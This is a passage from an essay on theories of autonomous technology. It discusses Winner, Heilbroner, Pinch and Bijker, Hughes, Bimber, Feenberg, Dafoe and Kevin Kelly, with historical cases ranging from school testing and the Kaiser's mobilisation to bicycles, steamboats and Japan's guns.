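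One form of it is the spread of technical standards to activities where they do not belong. Efficiency makes sense on an assembly line, but Evelyn Wood's speed-reading courses applied it to books, as though the purpose of reading were to take in the most information per minute. Winner prefers the advice of Friedrich Nietzsche, who wanted readers to go for a walk and think about what they had read.

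People also come to want things in the specific form that a system supplies, as when the wish to move about becomes a need for a car. The need then extends to whatever keeps the product working, such as a road network or a national telephone system. Winner remarked that he voted for his electricity company's entire system every time he switched on his typewriter.

His most telling example is school testing, where a test meant to measure education began to determine what education was. Universities wanted to know how well educated their applicants were. The College Entrance Examination Board, which runs admissions tests in the United States, had computers score multiple-choice papers, and the computers could register only pencil marks made in squares during a four-hour examination. Pupils and teachers soon learned what counted, and many pupils spent most of their final year practising for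 the tests. Educators began to worry that young people could no longer write. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers believed schools would not value writing if the Board did not test it.

The test had so much power over schools because universities rewarded high scores. A school that set the same paper only to find out what its pupils knew would have had little reason to change its lessons. Winner, following Ellul, writes that once people have adjusted their ends to their instruments, only an extraordinary act of will can reopen the question. But the College Board, under criticism, needed only an ordinary decision to add a compulsory essay to its main test in 2005. Pupils then practised the kind of essay that earned high marks. The Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most candidates in 2021. It could change the test whenever it liked, but it could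 not stop schools from adapting to the test while so much depended on the score.

### Systems that manage their own supervisors

Something similar happens to whole industries. Large systems depend on supplies, customers and laws that their managers do not control, and a surprise from any of these can stop production. So managers plan, and planning works better if they can control these outside conditions. Winner's key observation is that the system's goals are also an outside condition. If voters or customers can change what a system is supposed to do, its managers face a risk, which gives them a motive to influence the goals too.

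He describes five ways they do this. Firms escape the market by buying their suppliers, using their size to set prices, or signing long contracts, an argument he takes from Galbraith. They also influence the agencies that ought to regulate them. Railways, oil companies and public utilities had done this for so long that nobody was surprised when Standard Oil spent millions to oppose laws against pollution.

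When an organisation has achieved its purpose, its leaders look for another one. After landing men on the moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, flights to other planets and colonies in space, each time arguing that nobody should break up such a capable team. Companies also use advertising to create the demand that they then satisfy. Winner refuses to call the resulting needs false, because people really do have them. But he argues that a need cannot guide a system if the system's managers produced it.

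The remaining method is to announce a crisis. Defence officials say that a foreign power is ahead in the weapon they want to build, or an energy company reports a shortage that outsiders cannot check because the company holds most of the information. Winner particularly enjoyed the example of power companies that spent millions advertising electrical luxuries while warning the public of an energy crisis.

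This may not seem to be a theory of technology, because managers also protect their budgets, and officials also become too close to an industry, in organisations with very little machinery. Melman's objection, that people who blame the system stop looking for those who run it, applies here more than anywhere else in the book. Winner answers this kind of doubt by replacing "Who governs?" with "What governs?", in a passage that *Reframing Technocracy*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, singles out. He asks whether certain requirements control an advanced society whoever holds office. His best evidence would be that new managers with different opinions ended up behaving like the old ones.

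Winner suggests testing his theory by finding out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending results from goals that people set independently, and how much from goals that the systems' managers promoted. He did not carry out this test. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Congress paid for the space shuttle, but NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than four per cent in 1966 to about one per cent in 1975. Winner lists the American supersonic airliner among his examples, yet Congress stopped funding it in 1971 although its builders needed the contract badly. Such cases do not refute Winner, who claims only that reverse adaptation happens often enough to be normal and will become more common. But they show that a legislature can still decide whether a technology goes ahead, even when a powerful industry wants it.

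Winner disagrees here with Ellul and others who expected technical progress to end in control by an all-powerful state. If industries and agencies can sway the authorities that supervise them, a growing technological order may have no one at its centre.

### Complexity and the loss of responsibility

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), the English political philosopher, believed that people can be most certain about things they have made, because they put them together and can take them apart. Winner thinks that most people understand almost nothing of the technologies they depend on. He measures ignorance by the amount of available knowledge a person does not grasp, so everyone becomes more ignorant as science advances, however much they study. The writer Arthur Koestler had scolded modern people for refusing to learn how their taps and light switches work. Winner finds the charge unfair, since nobody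 has time to learn how everything around them works.

Winner calls the web of specialised jobs and connections around each person "manifest complexity". When engineers hide part of that web inside electronic devices, he calls it "concealed complexity". For example, a travel booking that once passed between several clerks takes place in a circuit. The booking becomes faster, but even fewer people can see what is going on.

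People can fly without understanding an airline, and Winner concedes that such ignorance saves time. But he thinks that people who know only how to use the products cannot influence how the systems are designed or run. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had a better objection. He argued that no decision-maker can survey a whole society, and none has to. If every agency looks after one interest and changes its policies in small steps, bargaining among the agencies will usually produce a sensible result. Winner asks what guarantees this. Modern cities grew through many improvements that each seemed reasonable, and they suffer from confusion and social ills that nobody planned. The Skolts are also a hard case for Lindblom, since every purchase of a snowmobile was a small step.

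Three examples from war show what may happen when nobody understands the whole system. In the summer of 1966, experts at the Institute for Defense Analyses examined the American bombing of North Vietnam and found no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. Military intelligence had counted the bridges, roads and railway tracks destroyed, but had no way to relate those numbers to the campaign's purpose. The experts then recommended a barrier of electronic sensors and new weapons, which Winner mocks as the next round of the same contest.

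On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. The army planned to attack in the west first, and one of its forty corps alone needed 6,010 railway wagons. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the westward advance. Moltke answered that the arrangements had taken a year to complete and could not be changed.

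Winner got the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who also reports evidence that the army could have halted the plan. This doesn't reassure Winner, because the Kaiser lost control either way. But the difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the trains could not stop, the only remedy was never to build such a system. If the Kaiser merely knew too little to contradict his general, he needed a second expert and an alternative plan, like the one for an eastern campaign that the general staff had kept up to date until 1913.

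The third example concerns guilt. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains that carried Jews to the death camps, told a court in Jerusalem that he was a small cog in a large system. Lawyers for Lieutenant William Calley made a similar plea after American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, while his superiors said that they could not have known what was happening in the field. Winner observes that people can therefore use either closeness to a crime or distance from it as an excuse. Courts still convicted both men. Israel hanged Eichmann in 1962, and an American court martial convicted Calley in 1971. But Calley served only a few years, mostly under house arrest, and no court convicted anyone above him.

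Winner expected computers to add to the difficulty. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had argued that someone who writes an evolving program may not understand its limits, and so does not deserve full credit or responsibility for what it does. Minsky was thinking of achievements such as winning at checkers, but Winner asked who would answer for such a program if it did serious harm. Winner thought ethics courses for engineers would not solve the problem if the engineers then worked in organisations where nobody could trace a decision to a person.

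### The creature that Frankenstein abandoned

Critics might call all this a Frankenstein story, and Winner accepts the comparison if they mean Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. The films added a bungling assistant who steals a criminal's brain, so the creature is evil from the start. In the novel, the creature wakes, smiles and tries to speak to Victor Frankenstein, who is so horrified by his own success that he runs away.

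The creature learns to talk by listening to a family in a cottage, and teaches himself to read from books he finds, including *Paradise Lost*. When he meets Victor again, more than two years later, he asks for a place in human society. Victor curses him at first. Eventually they agree that it is too late for that, and that Victor will make him a female companion instead. Winner calls this a technological cure for a technological problem. Halfway through the work, Victor imagines a race of monsters and tears the second creature to pieces. The first creature takes revenge by killing Victor's bride.

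In this reading, Victor's main failing is that he made something powerful and gave no thought to how it would live among people. The monster's looks and the ambition to create life matter much less. Winner thinks Victor was blinded first by the belief that his invention would be perfect, and later by the belief that it was a disaster he could do nothing about. Each belief excused him from looking after it. He thinks modern societies treat their technologies the same way, and that most technology encourages this, because people want a device so that they can have its benefits and forget how it works.

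Winner makes the creature gentler than Shelley did. He says that the creature caused a young boy's death unintentionally, whereas in the novel the creature learns that the boy is a Frankenstein and tells him "you shall be my first victim" before strangling him. Neglect may have made the creature cruel, but kindness would not have made him safe by then. The comparison with technology also breaks down because the creature can explain what he has suffered and what he wants, while a motorway or a power grid has no wants. The people who live with it therefore have to speak up, and Winner's remedies are largely attempts to give them a chance to do so.

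### Technology as legislation

Winner argues that technology is itself a kind of law, because it settles how people live as firmly as any statute does. He calls the result a constitution, which engineers and companies write piece by piece while everyone else pays no attention. Most reformers of the 1970s thought instead that technology needed more laws, and they asked which risks it carried, what it cost and who should pay.

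To act on this idea, citizens would have to debate large technical projects before anyone built them, and consider what sort of society each design suited as well as its price. Winner believes that different political ideals need different technologies. But legislators know roughly what a law requires, whereas Winner had argued that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. A debate in the 1890s over the future of the car would have been mostly guesswork. People could instead review a technology repeatedly as its effects appear, but that would be more like regulation, which Winner thought inadequate, than like drafting a constitution.

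Winner also offers maxims for design and openly admits his doubts about them. He wants the people who will live with a technology to help plan it. They would need time, training and real power over the budget, and it is hard to say who should represent the millions who use a power grid or the people who will inherit it. He also wants technologies to have a scale and structure that non-experts can understand. Engineers would then have to prefer simpler machines, and if applied strictly, the rule would forbid vaccines and microchips. It is easier to defend if people only have to understand what a system does, who runs it and how to stop it.

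Two other maxims ask designers to keep technologies flexible and to avoid making people dependent on them. A flexible system can cost more because it needs spare capacity or removable parts. A railway is also useful partly because it is permanent, so people can build houses and start firms near the stations. Dependence can be worth accepting too. A diabetic who needs insulin depends completely on the factories that make it and would die without them. Finally, Winner wants people to recover a sense of which means are appropriate and to be able to refuse a useful device. That would require a shared idea of a good life, and he admits that modern societies have pretty thoroughly lost the ability to judge such things.

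Winner thought that new designs would have to fit into a world already full of existing systems, and that no body of knowledge explained how to build differently. The counterculture of the late 1960s had shown him how easily a rebellion could fail. Its members changed their clothes, music and drugs but still depended on the same networks as everyone else.

### Dismantling in order to learn

Winner's last proposal, "epistemological Luddism", concerns technologies that already exist. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 to defend their wages and their trade. Winner's version is meant to produce knowledge. People would agree to take a technology apart without smashing it, or simply do without it for a while, and observe what happened to their habits and relationships. They could then decide whether to bring it back, and in what form. Nordmann, a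 philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, traces the idea to the political and artistic modernism of the twentieth century.

The experiment would need willing participants, someone to record the results, and a safe substitute for anything essential, since no hospital could simply switch off its electricity. Even a harmless trial may mislead people if everything around them stays the same. A family that gives up its car for a month, in a town where every shop is on the ring road, will mainly learn that it needs a car. Winner could reply that this is a valuable lesson, because the family would discover that the town's layout creates the need. But the family could not learn what a town with a different layout would be like unless the whole town took part.

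Something close to such an experiment happened by accident in the spring of 2020, when governments closed workplaces to slow the coronavirus and traffic almost vanished from many cities. Paris laid out temporary cycle lanes and later made many of them permanent. Residents had seen that the city could spare the road space, so nobody had to prove it in advance. Winner's method works best on technologies like the car, which people can give up briefly and take back easily.

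### Design as a political choice

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (*Daedalus*, 1980), Winner applied the idea of technology as legislation to single objects. He distinguished two ways they can be political. One is that a design can settle a dispute. His best-known example is the road builder Robert Moses, who put about two hundred overpasses across Long Island's parkways, some of them too low for a bus to pass under. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner says Moses did this to keep poor and black people, who travelled by bus, away from the beaches. Later scholars have disputed the story.

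Winner's other main example was a tomato-harvesting machine developed by researchers at the University of California. Plant breeders supplied a tougher, less tasty tomato that could survive it. Only large farms could afford the machine. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and tens of thousands of farm workers lost their jobs. Winner did not believe that anyone had plotted against the growers or the workers. The researchers had called their work progress, and the public had paid for research that favoured large farms over small ones.

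He also argued that some technologies need a particular kind of political order, whatever their designers intend. An atomic bomb is so dangerous that any state that has one must keep it under a strict chain of command. This is a strong case, though a government can still decide whether to have the bomb. Winner thought most other technologies were more flexible, so people have to examine them one at a time. An overpass, for example, can be built high or low.

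Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, reprinted the essay and explained why such questions seldom come up. People usually think of technology as making, which concerns only engineers, and use, which is brief and harmless, like picking up a telephone, talking, and putting it down. This division leaves out how a technology reorganises what people do. One of Winner's students once told him that an essay would be late because it had "crashed". Winner first took this as a comment on its argument, but the student meant that the computer had failed, and the two of them had to work out whether this was an acceptable excuse. Computers had raised a new question of fairness for teachers and students, which no engineer had intended.

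The book's main question is how people can limit technology to fit their best sense of who they are and what world they want. Its title comes from Winner's visit to the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station, on the Californian coast near his home town, where he saw a whale surface close to the reactor. In 2016 the plant's owner agreed to shut it by 2025, but in 2022 state legislators, fearing power cuts, voted to let it run until 2030.

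## Historians and sociologists test the claim, 1967–2015

A historian can ask whether technology follows a fixed course, or whether anybody controls it, without first deciding whether the result is good. The economist Heilbroner, whose view of determinism Winner used in his account of technological drift, tried to do this in 1967 but complained that he could find no empirical studies to help him. Later scholars produced some but disagreed about what the studies proved.

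### A fixed sequence of inventions

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. He asked why machines appear in the order they do, and how a machine affects the society that uses it. He believed that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so that no society can reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity.

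Like Ellul, he cited simultaneous invention as evidence. He also noted that inventors rarely jump far ahead of their time. Nobody in 1700, for example, was trying to extract power from the atom. He thought many scientists could predict in general terms what would be possible in twenty-five or even fifty years.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely before 2000. Richard Albright had a panel of judges review the list in 2002. They found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Technology was therefore fairly predictable over thirty years only in some fields.

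Heilbroner put more weight on two constraints. Knowledge accumulates gradually, which limits what people can build at any given time, and they also need the skill to make the thing well and cheaply. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and no steam industry could exist until metalworkers could do this routinely. Other industries then had to change their products to suit the new machine, which took capital that societies had accumulated slowly.

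These are good reasons to think that the steam-mill could not have come before accurate iron casting, but not that accurate casting made the steam-mill inevitable.

One of Heilbroner's own footnotes seems to weaken his claim that technology advances along a single grand avenue. To show that inventions arrive in clusters, he quoted S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. The clusters do suggest that people will find some way to fly once they know enough, but the 21 means of flying are also 21 possible designs.

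Individual countries do not have to follow the sequence from the beginning either. Much of Africa adopted mobile phones without building an extensive landline network, because engineers elsewhere had already done the intermediate work. The sequence therefore applies, if at all, to the most advanced technology in the world at a given time.

Heilbroner was more careful on the second question. The hand-mill needed craftsmen who could work at home and choose their hours, whereas the steam-mill needed operatives in one building who started and stopped with the machinery. Complicated production also needs more supervision. But the Soviet Union had much the same factories as the capitalist countries, so he thought Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He expected the computer to bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but did not claim to know whether they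 would work under capitalism or communism.

Society also affects the machines. Manufacturers in France and later England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner ended with what the philosopher William James called soft determinism, the view that technology strongly influences how people organise production but does not dictate the rest. He thought technology seemed to be an outside force because it spread through millions of market decisions and no one person decided the whole.

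### How the bicycle got its shape

If technology could take only one path, a simple and popular machine like the bicycle should have followed it. Pinch and Bijker (1984) argued in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* that historians had drawn the bicycle's single line of development in hindsight. In the usual history, the boneshaker of the 1860s led to the penny-farthing, with its enormous front wheel, and then to the low machine with a chain and air tyres that people still ride. But makers in the 1870s and 1880s offered several serious rivals, such as the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885). The usual history treats these as amusing dead ends, although some of them sold, and gives an important place to Lawson's Bicyclette, which failed commercially.

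Pinch and Bijker, both sociologists, describe technological development as alternating variation and selection. Makers produce variants, and which ones survive depends on the problems people want to solve. A problem exists only if some group has it. Young athletic men rode the penny-farthing partly because it was daring, so a safer machine did not solve anything for them. Women were not supposed to mount it. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that "the mere fact of riding a bicycle is not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church. Some people hated bicycles. A clergyman who toured on one reported that villagers threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels.

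The air tyre is the best evidence for their view. John Boyd Dunlop patented it in 1888 as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, according to *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes from the University of Missouri–St Louis. It was ugly and hard to engineer, and sports cyclists did not mind being shaken. Then they found that it was fast. On 18 May 1889 Willie Hume, the captain of a Belfast cycling club, rode on air tyres and won all four events at a college sports day, according to the Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre*. In 1890 a rider on air tyres won every British championship for the low "safety" bicycle. By 1893 the cyclists' union had abandoned its penny-farthing races.

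Sociologists call the end of such a dispute closure. In this case it came when people redefined the problem, so that a remedy for vibration became a way to go faster. Closure can also be rhetorical, as when advertisers just announce that a machine is now safe. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later article that criticises the approach, summarises the approach's boldest claim as the idea that design work ends because the relevant groups accept that the thing works for them, not because it works in some objective sense.

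This seems to me wrong about the tyre and right about the race.

Air tyres were faster whether or not anyone accepted it, but cyclists had decided to judge them by speed. In 1933 the French rider Francis Faure broke the world hour record on a recumbent, a bicycle he rode lying back with his feet in front of him. The next year the sport's international governing body adopted rules that kept recumbents out of racing, even though Faure's machine was faster.

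Recumbents are awkward in traffic and on hills, so ordinary riders might have preferred the upright bicycle anyway. Manufacturers have also kept the same basic frame since the 1890s, in countries with very different customs, which suggests that physics and the human body left few good options. Groups decided what "good" meant and chose among a limited range of designs.

### Winner's reply

Winner answered in 1993 with the essay "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". A black box is a device that people use without looking inside, and the constructivists had promised to open it. Winner agreed that they had found interesting disputes inside. He mainly objected that they lost interest once a design had settled, which is when it begins to affect most people.

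The snowmobile illustrates his point. A study in the style of Pinch and Bijker would follow the engineers and early customers until they agreed on a design. It might never mention the Skolts of Sevettijärvi, who had no part in the agreement and lost their herds afterward.

Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* says researchers look for people who explicitly give the artefact a meaning and speak of it in the same way. This works for cyclists and for people who throw stones at them, but it works badly for people who were excluded from the discussion or did not yet know that the machine would matter to them. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* criticises the approach on similar grounds, for saying too little about the groups and for separating a technology's development from its wider social context.

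Winner also thought that a quarrel among interest groups might rest on economic or cultural conditions that none of them had noticed, and that scholars who only recorded everyone's interpretation had no way to say that a design was unjust. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* replied that the leading constructivists, Bijker among them, were becoming more concerned with practical problems. This answers the charge of moral indifference but not the objection about deeper causes, which a scholar who cares about injustice can still miss.

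Pinch and Bijker's evidence about whether technology is autonomous conflicts less with Winner's than the tone of the debate suggests. They showed that people had real alternatives while a machine was new, whereas Winner was writing about those who had to live with it afterwards.

### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes based a theory on this difference in time. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain from 1880 to 1930. The physics was the same everywhere, but young systems differed with local politics. Around the time of the First World War, London had more than sixty electricity suppliers operating at ten frequencies, because its local authorities guarded their independence. Berlin and Chicago each had one dominant supplier.

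People can easily shape a young technological system, but it shapes them more as it grows. It acquires factories, as well as trained engineers, investors, customers and sympathetic officials who have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Hughes called this technological momentum. He set out the idea in an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a volume edited by Smith (1994) that also reprints Heilbroner's article.

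One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical firm BASF. Before 1914 it learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and the war brought huge orders for explosives. After the war its plants and specialists didn't have enough to do, so the firm turned them to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. This petrol cost more than ordinary petrol, but in December 1933 Hitler's government guaranteed a price for it in a contract with IG Farben, the combine that BASF then belonged to. Hughes thought the firm's momentum helped to explain the deal, but that momentum would have mattered much less if the government had refused to pay.

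Japan's electricity supply is a less dramatic example. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. The country never settled on one frequency, though a uniform standard would have been cheap in 1900. When the earthquake of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, companies in the west could send only about a gigawatt of electricity across the frequency divide.

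Momentum differs from autonomy because people can still redirect a system that has momentum if they push hard enough. The American car industry was as well established as any when Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, and by 1975 most of its new cars had catalytic converters. But the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change before people know its effects, and expensive to change by the time they do. Nobody has a good way to measure momentum in advance, and historians may call a system unstoppable merely because nobody tried very hard to stop it.

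### Three meanings of determinism

The political scientist Bruce Bimber thought that scholars were using one word for several different ideas. He separated three, in an article of 1990 that he later adapted for Smith's volume:

- On the normative account, people come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity, and stop asking moral or political questions. Technology then seems to run by itself.
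- On the nomological account, the laws of nature and the current state of technology allow only one future course, whatever people believe or want.
- On the unintended-consequences account, technology has effects that nobody foresaw, so nobody controls it.

Bimber argued that only the nomological account, which holds that just one outcome is possible, should be called technological determinism. He rejected the normative account because norms belong to a culture, which can change them. He rejected the account based on unintended consequences because wars, tax laws and marriages also have unforeseen effects, and failing to predict an outcome does not prove that it was the only one possible. He also concluded that Marx was not a technological determinist, because Marx held that people's desire to accumulate and to develop themselves drives technological change.

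In Bimber's terms, Heilbroner's avenue of technological advance is closest to the nomological account, and Winner's idea of technological drift belongs with unintended consequences. Ellul wrote as though he held the nomological view, but his best examples, such as the union leader who offended everyone by criticising productivity, are about norms. By Bimber's classification, Ellul was describing a culture that had adopted a bad standard.

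This correction is useful, but it does not solve Ellul's problem. A norm can be as hard to escape as a law if everyone who drops it suffers, so whether a society can abandon the standard of efficiency depends on what happens to it when it tries.

### Democratic redesign

Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who taught in Canada, was confident that societies can. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991) and later books, he attacked two assumptions: that technical progress follows a single line and that society must adapt to whatever it produces. He argued that engineers usually have several workable designs and that social interests help decide among them. The winning interest becomes part of the technical standard, which later engineers treat as good practice. He called such a standard a technical code.

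His example of the steamboat shows how a code changes. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed or injured more than five thousand people between 1816, when reformers first proposed regulation, and 1852, when Congress passed an effective law. Owners had said that safe boilers would cost too much. After the law passed, engineers saw a boiler that did not meet the safety rules as a bad boiler, and they did not feel that they were sacrificing efficiency to ethics.

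In the 1840s, British factory owners similarly told Parliament that shorter hours for women and children would ruin them. Parliament limited the hours in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing. Feenberg concluded that people outside engineering should have much more say in design, and that their demands can improve a technology.

He also thought that determinism helps those who already make the decisions, because nobody debates what nobody can change. Dotson (2015) described this antidemocratic slant as well recognised, and examined how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. Such a belief can help make itself true if it discourages opponents from acting.

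Feenberg's successes, however, do not show what happens when the better design loses to its competitors. Steamboats on the Mississippi did not compete with foreign steamboats that had cheaper boilers. The cotton owners did face foreign rivals, but Britain was so far ahead that it kept its lead despite a shorter working day.

### Selection among rivals

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on competition among AI developers, argued that critics had used the word "determinism" mainly to dismiss claims they disliked, and that those claims contained something worth explaining. In his explanation, people in different societies choose different technologies and institutions for many reasons, and some combinations bring more wealth and military strength. Societies with these combinations conquer others, attract allies, write the rules of trade,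 or are copied by worried neighbours. Eventually most surviving societies have the powerful combinations, whether or not anybody preferred them.

Pinch and Bijker had also described variation and selection, but they attributed the selection to cyclists, while Dafoe attributed it to rivalry between states and firms. He argued that a mild constructivism and his own theory are special cases of the same general idea, each correct at a different scale. A historian who studies ten years in one workshop will find people making choices, but over three centuries and a whole continent, the choices that weakened a society tend to disappear.

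The effect can be strong. Suppose two countries each have an economy of 100 units. One welcomes every new industry and grows at 3 per cent a year, while the other restricts them, for reasons its citizens endorse, and grows at 1 per cent. After fifty years the first economy is 100 × 1.03⁵⁰, about 438, and the second is 100 × 1.01⁵⁰, about 164. The first is about 2.7 times as large, so if it spends 2 per cent of its output on its army, the second must spend about 5.3 per cent to match it. The people of the slower country may well be happier, but they will find it harder to defend their choice militarily.

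The result depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If the cautious country grew at 2.8 per cent, its rival would be only about 10 per cent ahead after fifty years. Refusing a single technology rarely lowers a country's annual growth by two percentage points, so the calculation is much better evidence that societies must accept industry in general than that they must accept any one device. The gap may also close, since a country that falls behind can copy what others have already paid to invent.

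Nineteenth-century East Asia is the obvious historical test. Western warships and traders threatened both China and Japan. Japan overthrew its government in 1868 and industrialised, while China made comparable changes about three decades later. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng study why Japan rapidly unified and modernised while China, which had been centralised for much of its history, gradually disintegrated. Both countries eventually adopted Western industry, as Dafoe's theory of selection would predict. But the theory does not explain the thirty-year delay, during which China lost a war to Japan and then much of its independence.

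Other writers had reached similar views by a different route. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Bertram used rivalry between states to defend a version of Marx's theory of history, but claimed only that better technology increases a society's chance of surviving. This caution is sensible, because there are few states and they seldom fight to the death. Luxembourg, for example, has long survived without a formidable army.

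Explanations based on selection can also become circular, if whatever survived is judged the stronger choice because it survived. Dafoe avoids this only if he can measure wealth and strength separately from survival, which is possible for steel output and harder for institutions. Bagg, a political theorist, thinks some Darwinian account of culture is quite likely true, but he denies that social scientists must therefore change their practices substantially. Bertram and Dafoe can agree with him if they use selection to explain broad trends and leave particular events to historians.

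### When the pressure weakens

Dafoe's mechanism works only when there are rivals, adopting a technology gives a real advantage, and the rivals have no way to agree. When any of these conditions is missing, people have more freedom.

Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the late sixteenth century. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the Tokugawa family then defeated its opponents and restricted contact with foreigners, after which its officials limited the manufacture of guns and the warrior class returned to the sword. Historians have since objected that "giving up" is too strong, because farmers kept firearms to protect their crops. Still, with little military rivalry, firearms hardly advanced in Japan for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and rivalry returned.

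Poison gas gave armies little advantage. Soldiers in the First World War soon had masks, and the wind could blow the gas back. Governments could ban its use in 1925 without giving up much, and most armies did not use it against each other in the Second World War, partly because they also feared retaliation.

The value of an agreement depends on whether the parties can enforce it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, so a country could gain an advantage by cheating, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined, so those countries lost by staying out. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which reduced the sacrifice governments were asking for.

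### Which versions of the premise survive

The claim that technology shapes society holds up in Heilbroner's soft form. Steam power imposed factory hours on workers, but it did not determine who owned the factory. Hughes adds that a technological system's influence on society grows as it ages.

The evidence supports only a loose version of the claim that technology follows a fixed course. Some inventions cannot come before others, and rivals will probably pursue any that make them much stronger. But the histories of the bicycle and of electricity systems are good evidence that designs are not fixed. The history of the gun in Japan, and the thirty years between Japan's response and China's, suggest that timing is not fixed either. Ellul's stronger claim that calculation leaves people nothing to decide fails, because someone has to choose the measure used in the calculation.

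Whether people control technology depends on the circumstances. They can lose control through drift, when they decide separately and do not foresee the result, as happened with the Skolts. This can happen without any foreign rival. They can also lose control through rivalry, when they foresee the result but would fall behind if they stopped alone. Better knowledge and common rules can help with drift, but knowledge alone does little about rivalry, which requires an agreement that the other side will keep.

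None of the writers from Heilbroner to Dafoe had to assume that technology has aims of its own. Selection can make a process look purposeful when it isn't, as when moth populations on dark trees became darker without any moth intending it.

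## Kevin Kelly, 1994–2016: the technium as a force to work with

Kelly freely describes technology in terms of purpose, which most of the scholars who tested the idea of autonomous technology avoided doing, and he mostly welcomes the autonomy that Ellul feared. He came to the idea through biology and computer networks and at first applied it to single machines.

### Machines that people grow

In *Out of Control* (1994), Kelly described engineers who had given up specifying every detail of a complicated machine. One was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose six-legged robot Genghis had no central program to plan its steps. Each leg responded to its own sensors and to the other legs, and together these responses made it walk. Brooks got each simple behaviour working, left it alone, and added the next one on top.

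Kelly drew a general rule from such cases. Nobody can assemble a very complex system all at once, so people have to start with a simple one that works and let it grow. Programmers were already breeding software this way. They copied a program many times with random changes, kept the copies that performed best, and repeated the process until they had a program too difficult for a person to write.

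The designer may then be unable to explain the result or predict what it will do. Kelly thought this a worthwhile trade-off, though he admitted that such systems waste resources and take a long time to get going. For jobs that need complete control he recommended old-fashioned clockwork. So in 1994 he was describing engineers who chose to give up control of a particular machine. Sixteen years later his subject was technology as a whole, and nobody had ever made that choice about it.

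### The technium

In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) starts from the circular dependence of technologies on one another. A carpenter needs a saw to cut a hammer's handle, and a smith needs a hammer to make the saw's blade. Because "technology" can mean a single device, he coined "technium" for the whole network, including law, art and the tendency of inventions to lead to more inventions. In his usage, the technium includes the patent system as well as the technologies that can be patented.

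The technium is even broader than Ellul's technique. Ellul limited technique to efficient methods, so he could contrast it with the rest of culture and show what it damaged. Kelly includes a Shakespeare sonnet and a Bach fugue, because they too are useful things that a mind produced. He also includes people, and writes that the technium's autonomy "includes us and our collective minds". This makes the autonomy harder to interpret, because a technium that includes people and governs itself might just be humanity governing itself rather than a loss of control. Kelly needs the narrower claim that the technium moves in directions its human members did not choose.

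### Five signs of autonomy

Kelly grants that talk of a self-directing technium is "very poetic" and tries to define what would count as evidence for it. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A wildebeest can run the day after its birth, a human baby would die without its mother, and even adults depend on their gut bacteria. He lists five traits of autonomy: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance (securing energy and disposing of waste), control over one's own goals, and self-improvement. He counts anything with at least one of them as autonomous to some extent.

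No technological system has all five, as he says himself. In 2010 a drone could steer itself for hours but could not mend itself. A communication network could repair itself but could not reproduce, and a computer virus could reproduce but did not improve. (Reproduction, oddly, is not on his list.)

Requiring only one of the five traits is a low standard. A self-sealing tyre meets it by repairing itself, and a toilet cistern by refilling itself. The important trait for a theory about the loss of human control is a machine's control over its own goals. Kelly gives no example of it in this discussion, since the drone flies where its operators send it.

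Kelly looks for stronger evidence in the worldwide network of computers, which he says contained 170 quadrillion chips and about as many transistors as a human brain has neurons. These figures cannot both be right. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so there would be about two million chips for each neuron, and every chip holds many transistors. There would also be some 25 million chips for each person alive. He may have meant 170 quadrillion transistors, but that is still about two million times the number of neurons. Matching numbers would be weak evidence anyway, since a brain's abilities depend on how its cells are connected.

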